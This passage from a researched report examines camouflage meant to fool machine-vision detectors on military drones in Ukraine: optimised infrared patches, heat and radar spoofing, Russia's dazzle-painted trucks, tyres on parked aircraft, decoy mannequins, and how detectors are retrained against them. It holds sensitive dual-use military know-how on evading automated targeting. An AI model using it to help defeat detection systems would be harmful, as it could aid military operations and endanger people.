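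The 44 per cent figure is more relevant to a real vehicle, though it still relies on an estimate of how the patch would look in infrared. CDUPatch has a firmer physical basis because it uses the link between a surface's visible colour and the infrared energy the surface absorbs, so one printed pattern can affect both sensors.

Attackers can also fool infrared detectors by altering the heat they pick up. Chen and Chu describe a cardboard device fitted with small light bulbs, costing less than $5, that fooled an infrared pedestrian detector. Warming and cooling pastes, and patches of insulating material, hid people in more than 90 per cent of tests. Chen and Chu are uncertain whether such methods, tested on pedestrians, would work from the air, where the target is much smaller. For radar, they describe a detector that RAND researchers retrained on vehicles with metal corner reflectors. It reached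 an mAP of 56 per cent with the reflectors present, and the researchers expected that a large enough reflector, or several together, could obscure the scene completely.

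## Improvised camouflage in the war in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks painted in bold black and white stripes began to circulate on social media. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, cites an early Defense Express report, published on 30 May, of one such truck, a KamAZ. Russian crews had been laying old tyres on the wings of parked aircraft since 2023. Observers have described both measures as attempts to confuse software that recognises targets from the air. No evidence has emerged that anyone optimised either measure against a particular detector.

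### Stripes and swirls

The paint appeared while Ukraine was expanding its drone strikes on supply routes far behind the front. *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026) includes an account of the campaign by an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov. The corps modified small fixed-wing attack drones, including the US-made Hornet, and began using them in combat in January or February 2026. The modified drones can reach targets up to 250 km away, compared with about 50 km for the basic Hornet. In June, NDTV reported that open-source analysts had located about 150 strikes on Russian fuel tankers, trucks and other vehicles since early May.

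Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, described two designs on Ural and KamAZ trucks, one with roughly straight stripes and the other with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both covered most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. The broadcaster RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might be a later pattern in an evolving series. But Newdick's article appeared on 1 June, so the two designs became public at most a few days apart. Different units may have painted their trucks differently.

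Russia does not seem to have officially explained the paint, so its anti-drone purpose is an inference, though a plausible one. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article republished by Modern Ghana, attributes this explanation to pro-Russian bloggers. It also quotes James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, who thinks the aim is "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting". *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), published on the Russian site www1.ru, is more specific and names the Hornet's optics as the intended target.

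Many reports compare the trucks to the "dazzle" paint that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917, which made it harder for a submarine crew to judge a ship's course, speed and range. According to УНИАН's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*, some Ukrainian analysts dismissed the trucks' paint, arguing that dazzle worked only for large ships at long distances and makes almost no sense against machine vision, which works on different principles. This is a good objection to the naval comparison, but it does not rule out the paint working in a way unrelated to judging distance or speed.

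### Unfamiliar paint and optimised patterns

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns from very many example images to link colours, patterns and textures with labels. For Russian vehicles, those cues could include forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol. De Cubber said that if the training images contain no dazzle patterns, they would certainly affect the detector's performance. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that dazzle paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer looks like the training images.

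A program that optimises a pattern uses a detector's scores to guide every change. Someone painting stripes by hand doesn't see those scores, so they can't tell whether the stripes lower the score, raise it or leave it unchanged.

Painting a vehicle without knowledge of the detector has one advantage: the unfamiliar paint does not depend on any one detector's weights. An optimised pattern often works less well against detectors other than the one it was designed for. Improvised paint could cause errors in any model whose training images show only ordinary trucks, although the effect might vary between models.

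In simulations by Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, random coloured blocks hid most rendered cars from detectors trained on real photographs. This is the best evidence that unfamiliar paint alone can affect detection, though the result may not carry over to a painted truck on a road. The stripes don't change the truck's outline, height or shadow, so a detector that relies mainly on those cues might lose little accuracy.

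How clearly the stripes show up also depends on image resolution. A stripe 30 cm wide would span about five pixels in a drone image with 5.6 cm pixels, so the design would be clear. With 30 cm pixels, it would span only one, and the stripes would start to merge into grey. The resolution at which a Hornet searches a road does not seem to be public.

De Cubber's mention of the "Z" symbol suggests a distinction that most accounts of the trucks omit. A detector might miss a striped truck altogether, or it might find the truck but fail to label it as military. The second error would be enough to protect the truck if the software flags only military targets, but not if it flags every truck and leaves the choice to a person.

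### Tyres on parked aircraft

A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 480 km from the Ukrainian border. Crews also covered Tu-160 bombers there. The practice extended beyond bombers and Engels-2. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* matched a photograph of a covered strike aircraft to a satellite image of an airfield near Voronezh.

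Some observers thought the tyres might shield the aircraft from small drones. In an early analysis, The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that they might break up the aircraft's infrared signature or confuse cruise missiles that compare their camera's view with stored pictures of the target. It also said that nobody knew how well the method worked. Tyres could make the image match worse even if the missile carried no trained detector.

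Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, discussed the tyres at an event in September 2024. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), Moore describes someone searching overhead images for a plane and says that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

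Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" but did not mention Russia, its intentions or missile seekers in that passage. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) therefore reads too much into the remark by treating it as official confirmation of Russia's purpose. The remark is good evidence that a well-placed official believed tyres could defeat some computer-vision models, but it included no test result and does not show that tyres ever saved an aircraft.

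### Retraining in the field

Camouflage that fools a detector because it is unfamiliar should become less effective once it appears in the training data. A detector is penalized during training for missing striped trucks only if the images include labelled ones. Given such images, it can learn to treat the stripes as a sign of a truck, or to rely more on features that the paint leaves visible, such as the outline.

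The stripes could even make a vehicle easier to find. Newdick points out that developers could train a drone to look for them, because nothing else on the battlefield looks similar. A green truck is harder to single out because it shares its colour with trees and civilian vehicles.

Retraining does not settle the contest, because the other side can repaint. Humphreys told RFE/RL that developers would need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the scheme and start the cycle again. The outcome depends on which side is faster. Suppose a paint scheme stays in use for T days, and an updated detector reaches the drones D days after the scheme first appears. If the update works fully, then:

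share of the scheme's life in which it is unfamiliar = D ÷ T (at most 1)

If a camouflage scheme lasts 60 days and the detector is updated after one week, the scheme is unfamiliar to the detector for about 12 per cent of that time. An update after six months comes too late to help.

Moore made the same point about tyres, saying that if a new model takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and defeat it again. The event's host, Gregory Allen, cited his colleague Kateryna Bondar's finding that Russian tactics in Ukraine changed every week and that models had to keep pace.

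Central Command proposed letting the people who use a detector retrain it themselves. A user who noticed tyres on aircraft wings, or vehicles hidden under tarpaulins, would label new examples and update the model with them. About 100 suppliers applied to join an experiment with software that needs little or no programming, and the command chose five. It planned to give their models to five groups of users in October 2024 and to forbid contact with the suppliers during the test, because troops at the front would have no engineer to help them. The users would rate how easy the tools were to use. Moore presented this approach as a hypothesis that might prove wrong.

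Developers may not have to wait until they have enough photographs of each new paint scheme. Newdick notes that they can train models quickly in a digital environment, where they could render the same truck in many schemes. A detector trained on enough variety should rely less on colour, much as training with random patches made the Adelaide detector harder to fool. However, Newdick is unsure how hard it would be to prepare for an endless supply of new patterns.

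A military detector should also not become too tolerant. De Cubber told RFE/RL that a detector trained to find military buses should not start flagging school buses as well. A detector that accepts any large vehicle, whatever its paint, would find more of the striped trucks but would also flag more civilian vehicles, which share many of the roads under attack with military ones.

A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's government-backed defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that "we are continuously adapting too", but declined to give details. In July, an *Economist* article republished by Infobae quoted Brave1 as saying that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia. Both statements come from one side in the war, and neither includes figures.

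### How much the operator decides

Paint that confuses software rarely deceives a person. According to Defense Express, as reported in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, painted stripes would hardly affect an operator who already has the truck in view, and might not even be visible through a thermal camera. Newdick likewise expects the paint to affect infrared sensors less, especially at longer wavelengths.

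Accounts of the operator's role differ in emphasis. Brave1's spokesperson said that a human always authorises a strike. The Azov officer told Altman that the drones can recognise and attack a target without an operator, but that the unit's policy is to leave the decision to a person. RFE/RL describes a mode in which the operator picks an object the software may have flagged, and the drone completes the attack. That would allow one person to supervise several drones.

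The paint therefore helps most when the software is searching and nobody is watching the video closely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software flags 90 per cent of plain trucks but only 50 per cent of striped ones. If the operator looks only at flagged objects, half the striped trucks escape notice. If the operator also watches the whole video and independently spots 80 per cent of all trucks, only 10 per cent of the striped ones escape (0.5 × 0.2). That figure might be even lower if the stripes make the trucks easier for the operator to see.

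Once the operator has chosen a truck, the paint may help the drone track it. A tracker only has to match the truck from one frame to the next, so the truck does not need to resemble the training images. High-contrast stripes could give the tracker more detail to match, though nobody appears to have tested this on these drones.

### Reports from later in 2026

The *Economist* article also reported that some Russian drones now carried dazzle paint, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. In August, 24 Канал's *Россияне начали окрашивать военную технику в другой цвет* (2026) quoted Petro Andriushchenko, head of the Center for the Study of Occupation, who said that Russian forces had switched from painting trucks blue to painting them orange. He did not know whether they wanted to confuse the drones' AI, were preparing for autumn or had run out of blue paint.

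By November, Russian troops were placing uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns beside roads in occupied territory, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026). The displays imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. UNN says they are probably meant for drones with machine vision, but Фокус's *Манекени у спорядженні біля доріг* describes this as an assumption by analysts at the Ukrainian site Militarnyi. Unlike the striped trucks, a decoy has to look enough like the training images for the detector to report a target, so adding more photographs of real soldiers to those images would not expose it.

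Older kinds of camouflage remain in use. In December, the Russian war correspondent Andrei Kots described an infantry fighting vehicle covered in wet newspaper, in an interview for Украина.ру's *Журналистская БМП* (2026). The paper left dark areas showing so that the vehicle would blend in with a winter tree line. Kots did not present it as a measure against AI, and warned that drones could still follow tracks in the snow and detect the heat from a recently running engine.

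### No measured success rate

Nobody has published a success rate for any of these measures, and little is known about the detectors on the drones. Vesti.bg, citing *The Telegraph*, reports that developers trained the Hornet's software on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment, but does not say which model the software uses, its detection threshold or how often they update it.

Strike counts cannot show whether the stripes work. Most of the attacks that analysts located in May took place before the striped trucks became known. Strike videos also show only the vehicles that drones found, not those the software overlooked. Even if later strikes destroyed 10 striped trucks and 500 plain ones, analysts could conclude little without knowing how many of each had used the roads.

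The Azov officer told Altman in early June that Russia had no effective way of protecting its supply vehicles. But the officer was describing the defence as a whole, mentioned nets and men with shotguns, and spoke less than two weeks after the first reports of striped trucks. To measure the paint's effect, someone would have to run the drone's own detector on footage of striped and ordinary trucks of the same type, filmed on the same roads from the same heights, and compare how many of each it flagged. Ukraine's developers may have done this with captured footage or trucks they painted themselves, but they would have good reason to keep the result secret.
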